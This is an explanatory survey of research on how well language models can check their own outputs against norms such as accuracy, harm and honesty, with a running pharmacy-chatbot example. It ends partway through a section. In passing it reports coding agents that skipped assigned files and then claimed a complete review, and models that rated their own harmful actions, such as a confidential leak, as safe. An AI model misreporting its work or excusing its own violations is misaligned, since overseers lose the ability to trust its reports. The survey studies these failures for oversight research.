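# Which behavioural norms a language model can reliably check in its own outputs

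## What a self-check is and what it needs to know

A self-check is a language model's judgement of whether its own output meets some standard. Developers use self-checks to fix or block a draft, or to produce a training signal, and how far they can rely on the result depends a good deal on the standard. Suppose a customer on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back, and the chatbot replies: "Yes, 400 mg three times a day is fine for a week. I have checked the current prescribing information." Developers could have the model check whether this reply is suitably worded, safe to act on, true, lawful for the company to give in the customer's country, and honest.

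The answers differ. The wording is fine because it is short, plain and polite. The advice is both false and unsafe, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. Whether it is lawful depends on how the local regulator treats automated advice about medicines, which can't be determined from the reply. Whether the reply is honest depends largely on its last sentence. If the model never opened the prescribing information, it misreported what it did, and that would be true even if the dose had been safe.

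A norm is a standard, like each of these, that an output should meet. The model that writes the reply is the generator, and the model that judges it is the verifier. In a self-check, one model fills both roles, often under a new prompt. A verifier may return a bare verdict, a score or a critique, which explains in words what is wrong. It may also use an outside signal, meaning evidence that the model does not supply itself, such as a retrieved leaflet, a program's result, another model's verdict or a pharmacist's opinion. Much of the disagreement about whether models can correct themselves comes from failing to separate checks that use an outside signal from checks that don't. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that some well-known successes had used the correct answers during correction, which no deployed system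 could do. They found good evidence for self-correction where reliable outside feedback existed, but none for general tasks where a prompted model had only its own feedback.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

The word "self-correction" also covers three different acts: noticing that the reply about ibuprofen has a fault, saying where the fault lies (in the "yes", or in the claim to have checked), and writing a better reply. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models on these as separate tasks. The models learned to judge whether an answer has flaws, yes or no, to write a critique that names a flaw, and to write a new answer based on a critique.

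They then measured whether the models could describe the flaws they noticed. A model wrote two summaries of a passage, and the experimenters kept either the one its own yes-or-no score favoured or the one that drew the less severe critique, as rated by people. Choosing by the score gave better summaries, and the difference did not clearly shrink in larger models. On simple addition the result was reversed, so the gap depends on the task. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a model may be right about a flaw without having a reason to offer, because it can recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor, and guess. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verifier has found the fault.

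Models also have trouble locating mistakes. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to puzzles such as sorting words, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the right step, or correctly found no mistake, in 52.9% of cases. The researchers then gave PaLM 2, which had written the solutions, the true location of the mistake and let it resume from just before that point. It corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, and made at most 11% of its right answers wrong. Those models are old, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported the same trouble with students' work in mathematics, even when the model was given a correct solution.

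The form of the output affects how well a model can locate its own errors. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models reason in labelled steps. When asked where a wrong solution first went wrong, the models pointed to the first error or somewhere before it in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% for free-flowing reasoning. The consensus of three stronger models served as the reference. The models' difficulty in telling whether an answer was wrong limited the whole process. A single self-check flagged 68% of wrong answers but left only 67% of right ones alone, and acting on it made 10.9% of the right answers wrong while correcting 6.2% of the wrong ones.

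A model can even correct errors that it fails to recognise. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% of them as wrong but corrected 29% when told to check its work and fix any errors; GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and corrected 27%. The 82% may overstate GPT-3.5's ability to recognise errors, because Li tested recognition only on wrong answers, and a model that tends to find fault would score well on that test. When models correct errors they don't recognise, they are probably solving the problem again and doing better the second time. For the pharmacy, this means that an improved second draft doesn't show that the model could have held back the first.

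### Where self-checks come from and where they run

Several lines of work led to current practice. The critiques of Saunders and colleagues were meant to help people, and labellers who had them found about 50% more flaws in summaries than labellers who worked alone. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, had one model draft, comment and redraft without a person. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a model criticise and revise its answers against a written list of principles and then trains on the results. The LLM judge, a model prompted to grade outputs, came from the evaluation of chatbots, and it performs a self-check when the outputs are its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described the method and several of its faults.

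Developers run these checks at three points: before a reply goes out, while an agent is working, and during training. Before a reply goes out, a verifier can block it, and users receive any errors that the verifier misses. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) finds that when the generator and verifier fail on the same questions, training against the verifier's rejections removes only the errors that the verifier can detect. While an agent (a model that carries out a long task with tools) is working, a check can cover each action as well as the final state, but the check may not actually happen. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. In training, a judge's verdict can serve as the reward where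 no answer key exists, and the judge's mistakes then spread to the model being trained. In one experiment in Yue's *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a judge wrongly rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 98% of new questions of that sort.

Many current models already check themselves without being instructed to. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate self-check on one of the newer models is therefore a second check, and the errors left for it to catch are mainly those the first one missed.

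### Two intuitions that pull apart

People usually expect a self-check to work because judging is easier than producing. Many people who could not solve an equation can check a proposed solution by substituting it. Saunders and colleagues compare this to complexity theory, where a problem may have solutions that are quick to verify but apparently slow to find. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish this computational asymmetry from a factual one (picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it) and an aesthetic one (readers recognise fine prose that they could not write). Researchers call the resulting advantage the generation-verification gap and define it exactly in terms of how much a verifier's scores improve a generator's output.

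Language models can check a fact more reliably than they can recall it. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models learned to confirm the cure before they could name it, and when training moved on to other material, they lost the ability to name it before the ability to confirm it. GPT 5.4, a commercial model, showed a similar gap on real events. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right one about half the time, but when asked to check a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones.

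Two things weaken this as support for self-checks. The false scores came from the experimenters, whereas a self-check has to reject the model's own wrong guess, which the model has already treated as plausible. And when Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. A verifier with this fault would pass both the current dose of a drug and the withdrawn one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) questions the general assumption, arguing that models acquire the ability to produce more readily than the ability to understand. But it claims only that models understand less than a person with the same productive skill would, so judging could still be easier for a model than producing.

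One argument against self-checking is that a model that erred for lack of knowledge still lacks it when it judges its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) asks why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct one to begin with. The best recent support comes from *Verification Mirage*, in which Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical scans and then judge the answers in a fresh context. The verifiers accepted 71% of wrong answers, and each model's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for its own errors as for those of the other five. Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much, because in 79% of cases the new answer matched the old mistake or was compatible with it. Judging an answer about a shadow on a lung requires the model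 to read the shadow, which it had already done incorrectly. Judging became more selective when Jin and colleagues had the model check only one narrow visual distinction between the proposed answer and a rival, without showing it either answer.

How much a self-check can help depends on why models make mistakes. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate false answers from a model that doesn't know the right one from false answers from a model that does, and they find the second kind common across models and datasets. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) bases its case on this second kind, since a model that knows the answer can benefit from checking again. The chatbot may well have learned the warning about warfarin in training and left it out to be agreeable. If the warning appeared last month,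 after training, the chatbot can't produce it by reflecting. A verifier with different gaps in its knowledge might still catch the omission. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 models. Filtering answers through a model from another family raised accuracy the most, and filtering them through the generator itself raised it the least.

### What each check needs to know

A useful way to assess any self-check is to ask what information it needs and whether the verifier has it. Some checks need only the text, including the request and any documents that came with it. For example, the text is enough to check whether a reply is polite, under fifty words and in the customer's language. Other checks need facts or rules about the world, such as how two drugs interact or the regulator's position on automated advice. Others need access to the model's own beliefs and reasons, such as whether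 it believed its advice was true and what led it to say yes.

Some of the five norms have different needs in different cases. Harm can be evident from the text, as in a threat, or depend on a pharmacological fact. Checking accuracy requires only the text when the task is to stay faithful to a leaflet in the prompt, but it requires knowledge of the world when there is no leaflet. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) draws on a similar established distinction between contradicting the source material and inventing something that the material cannot confirm. For honesty, a log of the chatbot's actions would show whether it opened the prescribing information, and so whether its claim to have checked is true, but no log shows whether the model believed its own advice.

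A verifier may not use information even when it is in the prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave LLM judges a reference answer that conflicted with what they had learned in training, and the judges often failed to grade by it. Some faults are also omissions, which leave nothing in the text for the verifier to test. *Grading the Graders* (2026) gives a mathematical case in which the true solutions are 0 and 2 and a system offers only 2. Substituting 2 confirms that it is a solution but does not reveal that 0 is missing. Similarly, every sentence in a reply about ibuprofen could be true while the reply leaves out the one warning the customer needed. The verifier can spot that omission only if it knows what the reply should have included.

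Checks on beliefs and reasons are harder because it is unclear whether a model has any special access to its own states. Philosophers call this privileged access. A person, for example, knows that they are hungry without watching themselves eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example and takes from the literature the test that a model's report about itself should be more accurate than the guess of an outside observer with the same evidence. Some apparent introspection fails this test. Models can seem to report their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choice is, but they infer it from the style of their text, and a different model reading the same text does equally well.

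Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal activity while reading the question or another model's. On full test sets the two kinds of classifier performed about equally well, because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where the two models differed, classifiers using the model's own activity were about 5% better for factual questions but no better for mathematics. This advantage is modest and took a trained classifier to detect, so a model's self-report might carry less information. Models seem to have even more difficulty reporting the reasons for their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the correct answer came first in every example in the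 prompt. The models followed the pattern, but when asked to explain their choices they generally gave other reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes from a wider review that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

This suggests the hypothesis that the less a check needs beyond the text, the more safely a developer can leave it to the model alone. If so, self-checks should work best on tone and format. They should also work well on facts and law that training covered and that have not changed since, but they should need an outside signal for other facts and law. Honesty should be the hardest to check, because the missing evidence is inside the model and a leaflet cannot supply it. The hypothesis would be wrong if models judged their own writing so leniently that they misjudged even what is plainly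 on the page, or if they caught their own factual errors without help far more often than the medical images suggest.

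## How to measure whether a self-check works

Two measures of how well a self-check works are useful for testing that hypothesis. The first is how much the outputs improve when a developer keeps only those that pass. The second is the share of real violations the check catches, weighed against its false alarms. Both are more useful than the share of verdicts that are right, which is badly misleading when violations are rare, as they usually are in a deployed system.

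### The generation-verification gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the gap for a generator f and a verifier g as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average true quality of the generator's responses over all the prompts in a task. On a school mathematics problem, true quality is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier doesn't have access to true quality, so it gives each response a score, u_g, instead. The function w turns each score into a weight. In the simplest case, a response gets weight 1 if its score reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. f[w(u_g)] is the generator after reweighting, which makes each response more or less probable in proportion to its weight. With weights of 0 and 1, this is the generator without its rejected responses.

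The gap is therefore average quality after filtering minus average quality before. If 60 of a model's 100 answers to a question are right, and the check passes 50, of which 40 are right, quality rises from 60% to 80% and the gap is 20 percentage points. In a self-check, f and g are the same model.

For a single prompt, the gap between average quality with and without the check's weighting equals the covariance between a response's weight and its true quality, divided by the average weight. So a check helps exactly when it tends to give better responses more weight. A check that passes everything has a gap of zero, even if 95% of its verdicts are right because 95% of the outputs were acceptable.

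The gap doesn't reflect how many outputs the check rejects. A verifier that rejected 99 of 100 drafts and kept one good one could have a large gap and still be useless to a customer waiting for a reply. Lu and colleagues use a version called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It describes a system that keeps drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one. Across 144 pairs of generator and verifier, verifier gain matched the actual improvement more closely with up to ten draws per problem than with three. A developer can estimate verifier gain from a single round of verdicts, but should report the share of rejected outputs alongside it.

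The gap can also understate how well a check works when the generator is already good. If a model is right 99% of the time, even a perfect check has a gap of only one percentage point, and the remaining errors are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each prompt, they divide the gain from filtering by the largest possible gain, then average over prompts. Going from 90% to 95% on a question gives a relative gap of 50%, the same as going from 40% to 70%.

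The two measures can rank models differently. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 2.8 points from checking itself, and the 72-billion version gained 2.1. But the larger model started at 82% and the smaller at 49%, and the larger model had the higher relative gap, at 14% compared with 10%. For a chatbot that rarely breaks a norm, the relative gap better shows how well the check finds the remaining errors.

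### Three ways to obtain a verdict

Song and colleagues obtained scores in three ways. In a labelled choice, the model must answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score is the probability of "Correct" divided by the total probability of both words. For a reasoned score, the model writes a short justification and then gives a mark from 1 to 10 or a verdict of right or wrong. In a tournament, the model compares responses in pairs, and the preferred one advances until one is left. A tournament can choose the best of several drafts, but it can't be used to block bad outputs because it can't show that all the drafts are bad.

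Whether a self-check seems to work can depend on the method used. When Qwen-1.5 14B checked its own GSM8K answers, the labelled choice lowered accuracy by 5.6 points at one threshold, while a reasoned verdict raised it by 1.8 points and a tournament by 3.2. Reasoned verdicts were generally steadier, with small gains on most questions, whereas the labelled choice pushed accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. Scores from different methods were weakly correlated, so combining them helped. Qwen-2 72B gained at most 2.5 points from any one of three checks and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

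A failed self-check may reflect the method more than the model. Results can also make self-checks look better than they are. Song and colleagues reported results at the thresholds that had worked best, which somewhat overstates how well the checks perform. They tested mostly base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and the results for assistant versions were noisier.

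### Easier to check in theory

Sudoku seems ideal for self-checking. In its general form, the puzzle is hard to solve, but checking a finished grid only requires going through the rows, columns and blocks. Song and colleagues gave models 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, each with one solution, and let them reason both when solving and when checking. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering by its own verdicts raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. For the versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, filtering changed the score by no more than a tenth of a point.

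The small models produced few correct grids, but enough for a good check to help. The smallest was right 0.66% of the time, and a check that passed every correct grid and rejected nine in ten wrong ones would have raised that to about 6%. Model size doesn't fully explain the results. Llama 3.1 70B gained 5.5 points, but Llama 3 70B, which is the same size, lost 0.8. Song and colleagues suggest that models saw plenty of checked mathematics in training but very little checked Sudoku, so the smaller ones lacked the reasoning to apply even simple rules. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it.

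So a proof that checking is easier than solving doesn't show that a particular model can check. Lu and colleagues tested newer models and also found Sudoku, logic and mathematics easier to verify than questions of knowledge, but self-checks did little to improve results on any of their tasks.

### Where harm, law and honesty fall

Davidson and colleagues divide gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic, which also helps show what a developer can measure. Factual gaps have clear right answers, and researchers can trace the ability to check them to particular training data. Computational gaps, such as Sudoku, also have clear right answers, but the ability to check them seems to draw on a large and scattered set of training examples. Aesthetic gaps have no objective measure of success, and the ability to check them probably draws on even more scattered examples.

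Accuracy falls under the factual heading, although Song and colleagues found gaps near zero when models checked their own trivia answers. Tone is mostly aesthetic, and a word limit is computational. Davidson and colleagues do not classify harm, law or honesty, none of which fits under a single heading.

Whether an output is harmful can be a factual question, as with the two drugs, or close to an aesthetic one, as with cruelty in a message, which readers often recognise without being able to state a rule. Legal compliance usually involves factual, computational and near-aesthetic questions together. Whether a rule exists and is still in force is factual, counting the days of a cancellation period is computational, and deciding whether an advertisement is "misleading" resembles an aesthetic judgement, at least until a court settles it.

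Honesty is the hardest norm to classify. If a chatbot claims to have checked something, comparing that claim with a log is a simple computational task. Whether the chatbot believed its own advice isn't a matter of taste, since the question has an answer in principle, but no calculation or training document supplies it. Developers can't measure a self-check's recall on violations that nobody can label, so tests of honesty have to begin with cases where the experimenter has some independent evidence of what the model knew or did.

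### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs and 100 of them violate a norm. A check with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 80 of the violations and 90 of the 900 compliant outputs, 170 in all. Of the 830 that pass, 20 (2.4%) are violations.

Now suppose the developers measured that recall on violations written by people or other models, and that the check catches only 20% of the model's own violations. It then flags 110 outputs, and 80 of the 890 that pass are violations. That rate of 9.0% is only slightly lower than the 10% without a check, and the developers still lose 90 good outputs.

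| | No check | 80% recall | 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 0 | 170 | 110 |
| Violations that pass | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Violation rate among passed outputs | 10.0% | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| Share of flags that are right | – | 47% | 18% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 90% | 89% | 83% |
| Generation-verification gap | 0 | 7.6 points | 1.0 point |

The useful check has slightly lower accuracy than no check. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict. When 10% of candidates are wrong, a verifier has to beat 90%. The useful check would fall one point short, though it catches 80% of the violations. The correction gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which is rarely right when a miss may lead to internal bleeding and a false alarm to a second draft.

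For a filter like this one, the covariance formula gives a gap equal to the product of the violation rate, the compliance rate, and the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate, divided by the share of outputs that pass. Statisticians call that difference Youden's index, and here it falls from 0.7 to 0.1. If recall only equals the false-alarm rate, the gap is zero, because the check does no better than flagging outputs at random.

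*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 outputs, of which 83 were safety violations. The first judge caught 63 violations with 133 false alarms, and the second caught 47 with 69 false alarms. The second judge scored higher on accuracy and on F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right. As a filter, however, it would let through 36 violations, while the first would let through only 20. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of compliant outputs that pass. On that measure the first judge scores higher, 0.81 to 0.75. The paper's purpose was to compare how often different models misbehave. A developer who is filtering outputs also has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters, which no single score can determine.

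Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had fourteen models judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that passed exactly 96% of the valid feedback and caught exactly 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time. However, about 6% of the feedback it passed would still be invalid.

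When a check returns scores instead of verdicts, AUROC (the chance that it rates a random violation as worse than a random compliant output) summarises performance over all thresholds and doesn't depend on how common violations are. But a lenient check can still have a high AUROC. If a model adds two points to every mark, AUROC stays the same, because the ranking hasn't changed, but violations that scored 7 now score 9 and pass a threshold of 8. Leniency is a practical concern because 10 out of 10 was every model's most common mark in the score distributions that Song and colleagues plotted. AUROC is useful for choosing between checks, but once developers have chosen one, they need its recall and false-alarm rate at the threshold they will use. They should set that threshold on separate labelled data from the data used for the reported results.

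### Running the test

The test should use on-policy outputs, meaning those written by the model that will be deployed, in response to the prompts it will receive. The difference between 80% and 20% recall in the example is plausible. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. A test on an older model's errors will therefore tend to overstate recall on its successor's errors.

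Invented violations can also be too easy to detect. Davidson and colleagues give the example of France's capital, where a model can rule out "Banana" far more easily than "London". Using the model's own outputs also helps because models can judge their own work more leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) warns that off-policy tests can therefore substantially overestimate how reliable self-monitoring is.

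The test prompts should also be as difficult as those in real use. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers wrongly rejected more correct answers as problems became harder, often because the verifier solved the problem itself, got it wrong, and rejected the correct answer for not matching its own. A false-alarm rate measured on easy questions will therefore underestimate the rate on hard ones.

People then have to label a sample, which must include outputs that passed, because flagged outputs alone can't show what the check missed. Random sampling requires many labels when violations are rare. Among 200 random outputs from the example, about 20 would be violations, and if the check caught 16 of them, a 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from roughly 58% to 92%. It is better to seek out more violations, for instance with prompts that tend to provoke them, and to report the number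 behind each percentage. Developers should also decide in advance how to count missing verdicts. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of verdicts were missing or did not match the feedback they were meant to judge.

Developers can also use the labelled sample to correct the check's estimate of how often the model misbehaves. The check with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 17% of outputs, although only 10% are violations. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a standard correction from medical testing, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and divides the result by recall minus the false-alarm rate. In this case, (17 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) gives the true rate of 10%. In one of their examples, with a moderately good judge, about 200 labelled outputs were enough for a confidence interval less than ten percentage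 points wide.

The correction is unreliable for poor checks. If the developers mistakenly put the false-alarm rate at 9% instead of 10%, the estimate rises only to 11% for the check with 80% recall, but to 18% for the check with 20% recall.

Developers can't safely reuse these error rates when the generator changes, so each new version needs fresh labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions. Youden's index was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09, close to guessing, on those from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A small labelled set is also useful during training. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, suggest using one to stop training before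 a model that learns from its own majority votes starts to get worse.

All of these figures depend on the human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when labellers make mistakes, measured recall reflects agreement with the labellers, not with the truth. If labellers in the example miss 20% of the violations and wrongly mark 5% of the compliant outputs, they will label 125 outputs as violations, 45 of them wrongly. A check whose real recall is 80% will then appear to catch only 55%. This assumes that the labellers and the check make unrelated mistakes. If they overlook the same subtle violations, the check will look better than it is.

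At least two people should label part of the sample independently. Their overall agreement isn't very informative when violations are rare. If each flags 50 of 1,000 outputs with no overlap, they still agree on 90% of the outputs. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance, but Collot and colleagues note that it can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the labels are good. A more useful figure is the share of outputs flagged by one person that the other also flagged.

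Raters sometimes disagree because an output has more than one defensible rating, which is common for properties such as helpfulness and toxicity. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), judges that performed best under one way of collecting human ratings could be among the worst under another, because people and models resolve ambiguity differently when forced to choose a single rating. Labellers should be able to mark an output as open to either verdict, so that developers can report recall on clear violations separately from disputed ones.

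## How the question is put, and why models are lenient with their own work

A model can grade the same output differently depending on how developers ask. The pharmacy could ask its chatbot to rate the safety of the ibuprofen reply while writing it, in the next turn, or in a new conversation with the reply pasted in. Developers also have to decide whether to say who wrote the reply, whether to ask one general question or several specific ones, and whether the model should reason before answering.

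### Same turn, later turn or fresh context

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, judge outputs in three formats. In the same-turn format, the model produced an output and rated it in one response. In the later-turn format, the output appeared as the model's earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the fresh-context format, the user presented the output in a new conversation, by default without naming an author. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an output more favourably when the conversation presents the output as the model's own than when the output appears in a user's message.

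The models wrote patches for software bugs and rated whether the patches were correct, and the projects' own tests showed which ones were. The researchers also planted bad advice in the code's comments to provoke vulnerabilities, and the models rated the security risk of the patches that contained them. Other tasks covered actions on a computer, such as responding to a phishing email or forwarding confidential documents.

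When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. So it misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of a failing and a passing patch in a fresh context, and about 11 in 100 in the same turn. Its ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so a stricter threshold can't fully undo the bias.

Some of the other shifts were larger. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted advice. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Every model showed the bias on at least one task, but none showed it on every task.

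Developers can easily miss this because they often test a verifier on stored examples. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches, AUROC was 0.99 in every format, including those that presented the patches as Claude's own work. A developer who ran that test would conclude that the same-turn format was harmless, set a threshold, and deploy the check on the model's own patches, where it works less well. On a fixed set of essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models were on average harsher when the conversation attributed the essay to them, so self-review would look stricter. The bias does sometimes appear on fixed examples, as it did on 200 stored computer-use scenarios that none of the models had produced.

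A fresh context may help less with errors the model did not make itself. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, planted five errors in each, and had the same model review them. Reviews in a fresh session found 27% of the errors, and single reviews in the original session found 28%. The fresh reviews raised fewer false alarms, but their F1 score was only slightly higher (28.6% against 27.1%), a difference well within chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, with an F1 of 21.7%. These figures leave out one run of the single reviews because Song could not confirm that its records were genuine model output. Since the errors were planted, the experiment could easily have missed leniency towards mistakes the model had reasoned its way into.

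### Saying who wrote it

In a fresh context, developers can tell the model that it wrote the text, tell it that another model did, or not say who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues found that this choice made little difference. For any one model, average risk ratings of the insecure patches typically stayed within half a point out of ten across these wordings. Placing the patch in the model's own turn lowered the ratings much more.

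*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rate work more highly when it is labelled as their own, whoever produced it. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rated sets on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. Sets scored an average of 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled as the work of "another language model". All ten models showed this bias. Six both raised marks for sets labelled as their own and lowered marks for sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 only the second.

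The two results conflict less than they seem. On a scale from 1 to 7, a shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range, and half a point out of ten is 5%, so the risk ratings could contain a similar but somewhat smaller effect. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals marked from 1 to 10, the label raised the overall mark by only 0.2 points and slightly lowered the feasibility mark. Labels may affect judgments of taste more than judgments of security flaws, but neither study tested this.

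Asking "Is this reply safe?" without mentioning an author is safest. Telling the verifier that a rival wrote the reply would make many models harsher, but developers could get the same strictness by raising the threshold.

### Bare question or rubric

A bare question asks the verifier for an overall verdict, such as whether the reply is acceptable. A rubric splits that verdict into yes-or-no items, such as whether the reply mentions bleeding. Specific items might leave less room for leniency.

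Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with requirements that a program can verify, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test. They measured how often a judge passed requirements that an output had failed, then divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. On simple instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were statistically distinguishable from it. On code, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.

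That figure is less alarming than it looks. GPT-5's verdicts on code were right 97% of the time, so it rarely passed other models' faulty code, and dividing by a small rate gives a large ratio. Also, if GPT-5 misunderstood a problem when writing the code, the same misunderstanding would lead it to pass the code. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, and the ratio stayed above 7 in all but the easiest group. But they measured difficulty by how often all twelve judges were wrong, which doesn't show what GPT-5 in particular misunderstood.

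Scoring with a rubric produced about as much bias as giving a single overall score, and both produced much less than choosing between two outputs. Asking about one rubric item at a time was slightly worse than presenting the whole list, possibly because a narrow question makes it easier to explain a failure away. In medical conversations, judges were more lenient with their own replies on items that described a fault than on items that described something the reply should do. They were also more lenient on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. The medical evidence is weaker because the reference was a majority vote of five models, but it favours wording an item as "The reply warns about bleeding" rather than "The reply omits an important warning".

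A rubric can also give the verifier an outside signal, and this advantage may matter more. If a pharmacist writes the item about bleeding, the verifier no longer has to know that the output should include that warning.

The best wording also depends on the model. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, began with 37 models and five types of judging prompt, on tasks such as detecting harmful advice or personal information. They found that no type was best for every model. The models were older and mostly judged the outputs of others, so the results don't show which wording best limits leniency, but they suggest that developers should try several wordings on the model they will deploy.

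### With or without reasoning

Reasoning before a verdict can make the verdict steadier, but it does not reliably remove the bias toward leniency. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason when rating the risk of its own code and found no consistent change in the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce the bias on simple instructions.

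Reasoning is more useful when it lets the verifier work through a problem again. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of answers in which their own was wrong and the other was right. Models chose their own wrong answer less often when they reasoned first, and models trained for long reasoning did so least often. The relative improvement was larger in mathematics and programming than on multiple-choice knowledge questions. This makes sense, because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact it never learned.

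### The self-correction blind spot

A model may be lenient with its own work because it does not start correcting errors that it could correct. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting the same error either at the start of the model's own answer or in the user's message. For the sum 1 + 1, the error was "The answer is 3". A model that corrects the error in the user's message knows enough to correct it in its own answer.

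Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) ÷ (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

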